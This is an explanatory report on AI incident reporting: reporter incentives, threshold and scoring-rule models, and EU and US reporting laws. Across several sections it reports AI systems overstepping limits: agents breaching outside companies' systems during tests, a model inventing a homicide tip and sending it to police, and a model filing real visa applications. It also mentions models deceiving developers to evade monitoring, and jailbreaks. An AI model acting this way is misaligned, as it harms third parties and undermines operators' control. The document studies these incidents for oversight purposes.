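# Incentives in AI Incident Reporting: How Rewards, Penalties, Boredom and Career Risk Produce False and Missed Alarms

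## What an AI incident report is, who files it and how it can mislead

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators allowed, sent to someone who can do something about it. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug makers have filed reports like these for decades. AI developers are newer to it. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that oblige them to report certain serious events, and in October 2026 three US agencies added voluntary guidance: NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers incidents that occur while a company trains or tests its models. (NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency and CISA defends civilian networks. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.)

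The person or company deciding whether to write a report usually stands to gain or lose by it. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. An employee who reports may lose a job, while an outsider may collect a reward. Such pressures keep some real events out of the record and lead people to report others that never happened or hardly mattered.

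### Incidents, near misses, false alarms and missed reports

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators allowed. For example, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that in 2026 agents belonging to the developer OpenAI breached Hugging Face, another AI company, and that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

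A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In July 2026, for example, a model that the developer Anthropic was testing made up a witness account of an unsolved killing and sent it to the Philadelphia police through their online tip form. The police flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it to an investigator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

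The tip was arguably a full incident. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's "explicit or implicit" limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The tip probably meets that definition, because people testing a web agent don't want it to mislead homicide detectives, even if they never say so. Definitions based on harm give a different answer. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main ones in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the EU's AI Act and the OECD require actual harm, while several public databases also accept harm that nearly occurred.

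A false alarm is a report of an incident that did not happen, or that was far less serious than the reporter stated. For example, a business customer might report that a coding agent wiped its database when the logs show that one of its own employees did it. The term covers reports about AI systems, not alerts that AI systems raise. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* describes how, in October 2025, an AI gun detector at a Baltimore County high school flagged a student's bag of Doritos, and police came even though the school had cancelled the alert. The detector was wrong, but a report of its mistake would not be a false alarm, because the incident was real.

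A missed report is a real incident that nobody reported, though someone noticed it or could have. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. The record stayed in Anthropic's files until August, when staff came across it while gathering material for an outside evaluator, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

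| | Someone reports it | Nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real event** | *Correct report.* Incident: OpenAI tells EU authorities that its agents breached Hugging Face. Near miss: Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police where the false tip came from. | *Missed report.* Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system in January, and the record lies unread until August. |
| **No real event** | *False alarm.* A customer blames an agent for a deletion that an employee made (invented example). | *Correct silence.* An agent finishes its test without leaving the test environment, and nobody files anything. |

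An event can move between cells, as the January intrusion did when Anthropic's disclosure turned it into a correct report. The receiver, meaning whoever takes in the reports, sees only the left-hand column and so can't tell a missed report from a correct silence.

### Who can report, and to whom

The developer has the logs of what its model did in the company's own tests and products, and the details of the model's training and safeguards. An employee knows what managers heard about a problem, when they heard it and what they decided to do. Outside researchers know how a system behaves under attacks and questions that nobody at the company thought to try. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that these outsiders are also far more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and are independent of the developer's commercial interests.

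A testing firm working for the developer knows how it set up the test, and so where the test might leak. One such leak came to light in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access switched on and that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations. A business customer that builds a model into its own product knows which tools, data and permissions it gave the model. The user knows what they asked for and what came back. The victim may know the damage but not the cause, and sometimes does not know that anything happened. Two of the three organisations in the Irregular case did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

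Sidhu and colleagues stress that none of these parties can see every sign of harm. The Philadelphia tip is an example. From July the police had the message and Anthropic had the log showing what had written it, but Anthropic did not notice the episode until late September and told the police in early October. Automated monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

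Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may not see incidents involving those models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) concludes that reporting has to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. It is still unsettled who in that chain should file. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), written after a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

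Those who receive AI incident reports include the company's own team, regulators and neutral agencies. The company's team can read the logs and change the system the same day, and most people would turn to the company first. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had had trouble with a product, 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, take this as a reason for AI companies to open proper channels for their users. A regulator can demand answers and impose penalties, and reporters know this. A neutral agency collects reports but has no power to punish.

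A public database takes submissions from anyone and publishes what its editors accept. The best known, the AI Incident Database, had reached entry 1,697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. Many regulators would class this as police misconduct, but including such cases helps people notice new kinds of harm. However, public databases lack the activity logs, system details and tool information that investigators need (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*), so their editors can seldom determine what a system did.

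### Reading a count of reports

Suppose a regulator receives 20 reports in a year. The number depends on three quantities:

reports = (real incidents × reporting rate) + false alarms

The reporting rate is the share of real incidents that someone reports. With no false alarms, a regulator would get 20 reports from an industry with 100 incidents and a 20% reporting rate, and also 20 from an industry with 50 incidents and a 40% rate. The second industry is safer and more honest about its incidents, but the regulator can't tell that from the count. An industry that reported all ten of its incidents and filed ten false alarms would also produce 20 reports.

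Trends can mislead in the same way. Say a regulator improves its scheme, and within a year incidents fall from 100 to 80 while the reporting rate climbs from 20% to 50%. Reports double from 20 to 40, and a newspaper would call that a surge in AI failures. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026, when Anthropic's count of unauthorised intrusions by its models during cybersecurity tests rose from three in July to four in September. The addition was the January case, which the company found by searching more of its files.

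Investigators can check every report to find out how many were false alarms, but that won't show how many incidents went unreported. If 15 of 20 reports turn out to be real, there may have been 15 incidents, all of them reported, or 150 incidents, of which only 10% were reported. To find out, someone has to look for incidents in a way that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report them.

The formula also works only if everyone agrees on what counts as one incident. In the spring and summer of 2026 an Anthropic model, unable to load a practice version of a US government form, found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. That could count as one incident or 20. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures among the field's open problems, and a company that can choose will presumably prefer the smaller number. Duplicate reports,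 however, can lead to overcounting if the receiver fails to merge them. In the US records of aircraft striking wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources.

Reporting rates also vary by type of event. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm, to argue that near misses vastly outnumber harmful events. That is very likely true, but the percentages cover only the incidents that were reported. The real share of harmful events is higher than the study suggests if nurses log harmless slips freely but hesitate to report harmful ones, and lower if they skip the harmless slips because the form takes too long.

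### Aviation, hospitals and bug bounties

Most advice on AI incident reporting borrows from three older practices. One comes from US aviation, where pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

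Hospital staff record errors and close calls in internal systems, and US hospitals must report severe cases to state agencies. In one emergency department, staff identified most of the new incidents, and patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified others.

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. The company tries to reproduce each reported flaw and normally pays only if it succeeds.

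AI incident reports are harder to check than reports in the other three fields. People in another cockpit or a control tower usually witnessed the same flight, and a hospital has the patient's chart. A software flaw usually remains until someone fixes it. But NIST, NSA and CISA note that AI agents are nondeterministic, so the same instructions can lead to different actions on different runs. Failing to reproduce the behaviour therefore does not show that the report was false. The best evidence is the log of the original run, and often only the company that ran the model has it.

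The number of incidents to report also differs between fields. The aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975, about 40,000 a year, which is enough for analysts to find patterns. Hospitals have a steady flow of minor events, and one estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful ones. A large bounty programme can also expect regular submissions. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in more than 141,000 test transcripts, about one in every 47,000. That figure covers only serious intrusions in one company's cybersecurity tests, and minor misbehaviour in everyday products may be far more common. But a receiver will get so few reports of the gravest events that one unusually diligent company could change the apparent trend.

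Reporters also differ in whether they operated the system themselves. A pilot often reports a flight they flew, and a nurse may report a mistake by their own team, but both work in larger organisations where colleagues can contradict them. Bounty hunters don't work for the company they report to. When an AI developer reports an incident from its own tests, the same company ran the model, kept the logs, judged how serious the event was and wrote the report. An outsider who doubts the account has little to compare it with.

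Wei and Heim examined these reporting schemes in nine US industries and described each along seven dimensions, including who reports to whom, how close to actual harm an event must come, whether the law requires a report and whether the reporter's name stays hidden. A scheme's goal constrains most of the other dimensions. The goal may be to help an industry learn from failures or to hold someone accountable for them. Few schemes manage both, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them for what they write. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems.

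They also doubt that the aviation model will transfer to AI. AI developers compete hard and guard technical details that a safety analyst would need. Labour unions, which help run some of the other aviation schemes, barely exist in the AI industry. The model was hard to transfer even to railways, which are more like airlines than AI companies are. The US rail regulator set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

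## Working out what each reporter gains or loses by raising an alarm

The railroads that quit the confidential scheme had compared its costs with its benefits. Someone who notices a possible AI incident makes the same comparison about reporting it, though seldom with numbers. Writing the comparison as a formula shows which parts of a reporting scheme keep people quiet, and how a scheme can encourage reporting too much and attract reports that nobody needs. The figures below are invented. Their unit is the receiver's cost of triaging one report, where triage is the first check that decides which reports get a full investigation.

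### The reporting threshold

Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees in a log that an agent connected to a server outside its test environment. The agent may have broken in, or a colleague may have opened the connection and forgotten to write it down. Let p be the probability, in the engineer's own opinion, that the incident is real. Whether a report pays depends on four more quantities:

- C is what a report costs the engineer in any case, such as time, awkwardness with colleagues or a stalled career.
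- R is what the engineer gains if the alarm is right, such as a bonus or credit for the discovery.
- F is the further cost if the alarm is wrong, such as a reprimand.
- S is the expected cost of silence about a real incident. If there is a 10% chance that someone finds out later, and the penalty is then 50, S is 5.

By reporting, the engineer can expect to get pR − (1 − p)F − C. By keeping quiet, they can expect −pS. Reporting pays when pR − (1 − p)F − C is greater than −pS, which rearranges to p(R + S + F) > C + F. The reporting threshold, meaning how likely the engineer must think it that the incident is real before reporting pays, is therefore

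p* = (C + F) / (R + S + F)

Adding 5 to R, the reward for speaking, lowers the threshold as much as adding 5 to S, the penalty for silence. The cost of a false alarm matters only to people who are unsure. An engineer who is certain (p = 1) reports whenever R + S is more than C. If C is larger than R + S, p* is above 1 and the engineer stays silent even when certain.

### The threshold that would suit everyone else

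Triaging a report uses resources worth T whether the report is true or false, and a true report lets someone avoid harm worth H. Society benefits from a report when pH is greater than T, where p is the probability that the report is true, so the ideal threshold for reporting is T/H. If T = 1 and H = 50, the threshold is 0.02, and the receiver should want to hear from anyone who sees at least a one-in-fifty chance that an incident is real.

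Doctors have reasoned like this for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease from the benefits and risks of testing and treatment. The doctor should do nothing below the lower probability, test between the two, and treat without further tests above the higher one. For an AI incident report, triage is the equivalent of the test. If the incident is likely enough and dangerous enough, the receiver should ask the company to switch the system off before anyone has finished checking the report.

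T and H are both hard to estimate. H includes only the harm that a report could still prevent, which may be little if the company has already fixed the fault. T can be large. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years. T also rises if bored reviewers miss things.

Signal detection theory explains why no threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed reports. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma. Eye pressure tends to be higher in people with the disease, but the two ranges overlap, so wherever a doctor sets the cut-off, some patients will fall below it or some healthy people above it. In the paper's breast cancer screening example, acting on a 5% probability of cancer finds 80 of every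 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2% finds 95 cancers but wrongly alarms 50 women. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, which for AI incidents usually means better logs.

Their formula for the best cut-off also depends on how common the condition is. Let r be the share of odd log entries that come from real incidents. With T = 1 and H = 50, an entry justifies a report if it is at least (1 − r)/r × 1/49 times as likely to appear in a real incident as in a harmless event. If one odd entry in 1,000 is real, the entry must be about 20 times as likely in a real incident. If one in ten is real, even weak evidence is enough. The threshold for p is 0.02 in both cases, provided that the engineer accounted for how rare incidents are when estimating p. Organisations can forget to do this. Makers of HIV blood tests kept their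 cut-offs fixed across groups where infections ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 people.

People doing the same job can also have very different thresholds. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked more than 250 technicians to look for cracks. Some raised no false alarms, while others called nearly every sound specimen cracked. Skill also differed from base to base, but Swets and colleagues conclude that nobody had control over where the technicians set their thresholds. The technicians had no obvious personal stake in the answer, but people who report AI incidents usually do.

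### Five reporters compared

The table applies the formula to an engineer and a bounty hunter under different rules. The ideal threshold is 0.02 throughout.

| Reporter | C | F | R | S | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who risks a career | 20 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 (never reports) |
| The same engineer, reporting confidentially | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.4 |
| The same engineer, confidential and not blamed for honest error | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.025 |
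| Bounty hunter with cheap AI-written reports | 0.05 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| The same bounty hunter, with a deposit of 2 lost on false reports | 0.05 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0.02 |

An unprotected engineer loses 20 by reporting an incident they are sure happened and only 5 by hiding it. If the report is confidential, so that only the receiver knows who wrote it, the engineer will report, but only when they think the chance of a real incident is close to 50%. If they think there is a 10% chance that an agent broke into another company's server, a report would be worth 4 to society on average (a tenth of 50, less the triage). But it would leave the engineer 3 worse off than silence, so they don't report it.

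A promise not to blame honest mistakes removes F and most of what remains of C, leaving the engineer little to lose except the time it takes to fill in a form. Both reductions are needed to bring the threshold close to the ideal. Removing F alone lowers it from 0.4 to 0.25, and cutting C to 0.2 alone lowers it to 0.22, but doing both lowers it to 0.025.

If the company left the risks in place and paid the engineer to report instead, the reward would have to be 1,485 to bring the unprotected engineer's threshold down to 0.02. Someone who reports at one-in-fifty odds is wrong 49 times for each time they are right, so they incur C fifty times and F 49 times, and a single reward has to cover all of it. For doubtful incidents, removing the risks of reporting therefore costs the company far less than offsetting them with a reward.

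The bounty hunter, by contrast, gains by reporting too much. If an AI system writes the reports, each one costs almost nothing, and a prize of 100 makes it worth sending any report with more than a 1-in-2,000 chance of being right. Suppose the hunter sends 2,000 reports, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance. About two will be real, and together they save society 100, but the receiver spends 2,000 on triage. A deposit of 2, which the hunter forfeits if the report is false, brings the threshold back to 0.02. The deposit works only if triage is accurate, because a careless receiver would also keep the deposits of people who were right.

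In theory, the receiver could set the threshold exactly right by charging every reporter the cost of triage and paying them the full value of the harm avoided. With C = 1, R = 50 and nothing else at stake, the threshold p* is 1/50. Nobody could run this scheme for employees, because an employee's C includes risks that the receiver does not set.

R and F depend on what the receiver decides, and receivers make mistakes or ignore reports. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models staff in Britain's National Health Service who must decide whether to report a violation to their managers. Its threshold is the same as p* with S set to zero, except that Ercole's probability is the chance that management accepts the report, whether or not it is true. If the receiver confirms only a share v of true reports, the threshold in the formula above becomes (C + F) / (S +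 v(R + F)). For the engineer with confidentiality alone, a receiver who confirms half of the true reports raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.53.

Ercole also concludes that laws protecting whistleblowers can persuade more of them to report, but that the number of confirmed cases stays the same if managers reject the reports anyway. Ercole therefore recommends judging such laws by how many investigations confirm a concern rather than by how many concerns staff raise.

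### Reports that state a probability

A yes-or-no report doesn't show how sure the reporter was. The receiver can't tell an engineer who saw a 3% chance that the incident was real from one who saw a 90% chance, so it can't deal with the 90% case first. It could ask every reporter to state this probability, q, but getting them to state what they believe is difficult.

Rewarding people for confident answers that turn out right encourages them to overstate their confidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of Skylar, a forecaster whose payment equals the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She thinks there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, she earns 0.54 on average. If she reports that sun is certain, she earns 0.70 on average.

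The quadratic scoring rule, also known as the Brier score, removes the temptation. The reporter loses K(1 − q)² if the incident proves real and Kq² if it does not, where K is the size of the stake. The expected loss is

K[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = K(q − p)² + Kp(1 − p)

The reporter can't change Kp(1 − p), which depends only on what they believe. They can reduce K(q − p)² to zero by stating q = p, and any other answer raises their expected penalty.

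Now suppose the reporter also has a private benefit b per unit of alarm, so that stating q brings them bq on top of the score. A researcher might get more press coverage for a 90% warning than for a 30% one. The reporter will choose q to make bq − K(q − p)² as large as possible. The slope of that expression, b − 2K(q − p), is zero at

q = p + b/(2K)

With b = 40 and K = 100, the bias is 0.2, so the researcher reports a belief of 0.3 as 0.5. Raising K to 1,000 cuts the bias to 0.02. A private cost makes b negative, so a company with b = −40 and K = 100 would report a belief of 0.3 as 0.1 and a belief of 0.15 as zero.

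If the receiver knew b, it could correct for it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and who asks a weather forecaster related to the hall's owner about the chance of rain. An ordinary scoring rule would not keep the forecaster honest, but the mayor can restore honesty by deducting from the forecaster's pay whatever the forecaster gains from the choice of venue. When the mayor knows that gain only roughly, the forecaster may still lie, but Boutilier proves a limit on how far, which tightens as the mayor's estimate improves or the scoring stake grows. In the example above, a receiver who knows only that b lies between 30 and 50 can deduct 40q and reduce the bias to at most 0.05.

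The forecaster receives the whole gain when the mayor picks the hall. Many reporters of AI incidents probably face the same kind of incentive, because a receiver either opens an investigation or doesn't. Suppose the receiver investigates whenever the stated probability is 0.5 or more, and an investigation is worth 4 to the reporter. With K = 100, everyone whose belief lies between 0.3 and 0.5 will state exactly 0.5, and everyone else will report their true belief. A large number of reports at exactly the cut-off would be a reason for suspicion.

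Raising K to fix these problems exposes either the reporter or the receiver to larger losses. With K = 1,000, an honest reporter who thinks the odds are even can expect to lose 250, and few volunteers would accept that. If the receiver paid everyone a flat 1,000 to compensate, people could collect it by submitting non-events and rating them at zero. Scoring therefore seems better suited to staff and hired reviewers, who have to rate whatever cases they get, than to strangers who choose what to send.

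Delay distorts reports even when the reporter has no private stake. According to *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), forecasters who value earlier scores more will lean towards the outcome that settles first. Suppose investigators confirm real incidents within a week but need a year to rule out false ones, and the reporter gives 20% less weight to a score received a year later. A reporter who believes there is a 30% chance that an incident is real will then report about 35%.

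A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. A researcher who says that an agent will probably leak customer data may prompt the company to fix the agent, and then lose the stake because no leak occurred. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) analyses such forecasts and adds audits whose expected penalty grows as the stated probability moves away from the forecaster's real belief. Reports of events that are already over do not have this problem.

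### Who gains from an alarm, and who loses

A company that reports its own incident worries mostly about liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, warns that firms suppress the findings of technical investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. It points to signs of this in cyber insurance and says there is no reason why AI should be different. Companies also fear giving away trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) compares this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where the same fear has contributed to under-reporting.

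Users have less to lose by reporting an incident, but they also have less reason to report one. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on X for cases of AI systems scheming against their users or operators. These posts probably over-represent dramatic behaviour, because people seldom write about dull failures. Confidentiality may also prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts, so the businesses that use AI agents for the most serious work may be the least likely to discuss their failures.

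Whistleblowers often have several motives at once. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that money played a part in eight of their 30 cases and a grudge in at least ten, while roughly half of the whistleblowers damaged their careers by speaking up. A report written out of spite may still be true, but spite is a positive b, so the receiver should expect the account to be somewhat exaggerated.

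The table lists what each type of reporter may gain or lose. These motives are plausible, but nobody has measured how common most of them are among people who report AI incidents.

| Reporter | Private benefits of an alarm | Private costs of an alarm | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the developer | Reward money, influence over safety decisions, revenge on a manager | Career, friendships at work, time | Silence in most cases, exaggeration in a few |
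| Developer, about its own system | Legal cover, a name for candour, influence over future rules | Liability, share price, trade secrets, staff time | Late, mild or vague reports |
| Developer, about a competitor's system | Harm to a rival | A lawsuit, retaliation in kind | Exaggeration |
| Testing firm | Fame for a striking discovery, legal cover | Loss of the client, liability for its own mistakes | Understatement when the client can veto publication |
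| Outside researcher or bounty hunter | Money, fame, influence | Time, loss of access to the model, legal threats | Inflated severity, many weak reports |
| Business customer | Legal cover, a refund | Liability to its own customers, confidentiality, time | Silence, or blaming the model for the customer's own error |
| User | Attention online, a refund | Time | Few reports, mostly of dramatic events |
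| Hired reviewer | Relief from dull work, credit for a catch | Paperwork, blame for a false alarm | Either direction, depending on workload |

Legal cover can turn a company that hides incidents into one that reports everything. Once the penalty for silence is large enough, a company's lawyers will tell it to report every doubtful event. This is called defensive reporting, and it corresponds to a very large S in the formula. With C = 1, F = 0 and R = 0, an S of 50 gives the ideal threshold of 0.02, but an S of 5,000 gives 0.0002, which is lower than the bounty hunter's threshold.

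### Why reports get vaguer as interests diverge

A scoring rule can penalize a wrong report only if someone can check it, and often nobody outside the company can check whether an incident really had "limited impact". Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. When their interests differ, the sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies.

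Suppose, for example, that an incident's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The regulator wants its response to match the severity, and the company wants a response 0.1 milder. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would report a 0.7 incident as 0.6. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the company would then subtract more, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the figures.

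Even when the regulator can't trust exact figures, it can trust a choice between two vague words. Suppose the company says "minor" for any severity below 0.7 and "serious" for anything above. The regulator responds with the average of each range, which is 0.35 for "minor" and 0.85 for "serious". At a severity of exactly 0.7, the company would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it does not care which word it uses. It prefers "minor" for anything milder, but for anything worse it prefers to admit that the incident was serious, because it does want the problem dealt with and a response of 0.35 would be too weak.

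The further apart the company's and the regulator's interests are, the fewer categories the company's reports can usefully distinguish. If the company wanted a response only 0.02 milder than the regulator did, up to five categories would be usable. At a difference of 0.25 or more, none are, and the regulator learns nothing from what the company writes. A regulator who responds to vague reports by requiring a longer form may therefore receive more text but no additional information.

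This fits what Bommasani and colleagues say about existing schemes. Compliance can be low even where the law requires a report, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting works better for risks that reporters themselves want fixed, or when combined with a safe harbour (a legal rule that protects people from liability for what they disclose in good faith). A safe harbour gives the company less reason to want a milder response, so a more exact report becomes believable.

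*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one extreme and verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, as the other, and places most real communication between them. A written summary of an AI incident is close to cheap talk. If the regulator also requires the original logs, the company can still leave things out, but it would have to falsify records to describe a six-hour intrusion as brief.

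### What the model leaves out

The analysis so far assumes that someone has noticed something odd and is deciding whether to speak, but many incidents never get that far. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel in which someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and make a record that survives before anyone can disclose the incident. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, only about a third of incidents ever reach a possible reporter, and changing C, F, R or S won't recover the rest. Slow and widely spread harms are the least likely to get through. The framework gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, where no single victim has the money to pursue a case and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

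The formula also treats the reporter as someone who adds up personal gains and losses, but conscience matters too. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 26 of their 30 whistleblowers and a financial one in eight. Raising S adds guilt to the formula. The unprotected engineer, who never reports at S = 5, would report at even odds that the incident was real if silence about a real incident felt as bad as a loss of 50. However, the 30 cases come from lists of well-known whistleblowers, all of whom spoke up, so they don't show how many people with a conscience keep quiet. A scheme that relies on conscience alone will probably catch the outrageous cases and miss the doubtful ones, because people feel less guilt about staying silent when they aren't sure that anything happened.

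Loyalty mostly discourages reporting, by raising C. An engineer may be willing to embarrass a company but not the three colleagues who set up the test. What looks like loyalty can also be self-protection. In Ercole's model, colleagues who privately believe a whistleblower still refuse to back them up, because giving evidence would expose their own conduct to the investigators. Protecting the whistleblower's job doesn't remove that risk, so Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who come forward, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer cartel members.

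Finally, the formula describes a single decision, but a developer may deal with the same regulator for years, and its past reports affect how the regulator reads the next one. This can encourage honesty, because a company with a record of accurate reports has a reputation to lose by shading the truth, even when lying carries no direct penalty. Past experience can also discourage reporting. Staff who see a colleague punished for a report will expect the same treatment, regardless of the written policy.

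Ercole describes a slower kind of damage that requires no bad faith. Managers change jobs, and their successors inherit files in which old reports are marked "unsubstantiated" with no record of whether anyone investigated them. Suppose a new manager thinks the staff are equally likely to be careful reporters, whose reports are true 80% of the time, or careless ones, whose reports are true 40% of the time. The manager also assumes that predecessors investigated half of all reports. Five "unsubstantiated" entries in a row should then lower the manager's confidence that the staff are careful from 50% to about 19%, even if all five reports were true and nobody investigated them.

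## Deciding which events must be reported, and how soon

A reporting law raises S, the expected cost of silence, only for events that fit its definition. If a company's lawyers see a one-in-five chance that an event legally counts, the expected penalty for hiding it is a fifth of what it would be if the event certainly counted. Widening the definition can therefore raise S more than increasing the fine would. How long a company may legally stay silent depends on both the number of days allowed and the event from which they are counted.

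### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national authorities, according to the law firm Hunton.

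Both duties depend on what the Act calls a "serious incident". DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, lists the outcomes that qualify: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. These outcomes count whether the AI system caused them directly or indirectly. Many of the terms are vague or undefined, and companies have complained that they can't build a reporting process around them.

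"Without undue delay" sets no specific deadline, but a voluntary code of practice does. Signatories, including OpenAI, have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The code also allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death.

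Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement also covers the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone has to report under Article 73 before those dates.

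In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable) to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define these identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four triggers require actual harm:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
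- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

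A thief could copy the weights of a frontier model, and the developer would have no duty to tell California unless somebody got hurt.

| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Applies since August 2025; AI Office can enforce it since August 2026 |
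| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the AI Office if one company built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it | Applies since August 2026; most high-risk requirements postponed |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | In force |
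| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | DIGIT, an agency that the Act created | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | A state agency | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

No federal law clearly requires developers to report such events, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately. The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. Without a definition of what to disclose, a company can't know when it has broken the rule, even though "immediately" sounds stricter than 72 hours.

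The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is more precise but voluntary, and it covers less. If an attacker hijacks an agent through hidden instructions, the event does not count as a control incident, because an outsider directed the agent. The task force's process is meant to include jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards.

### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face breach?

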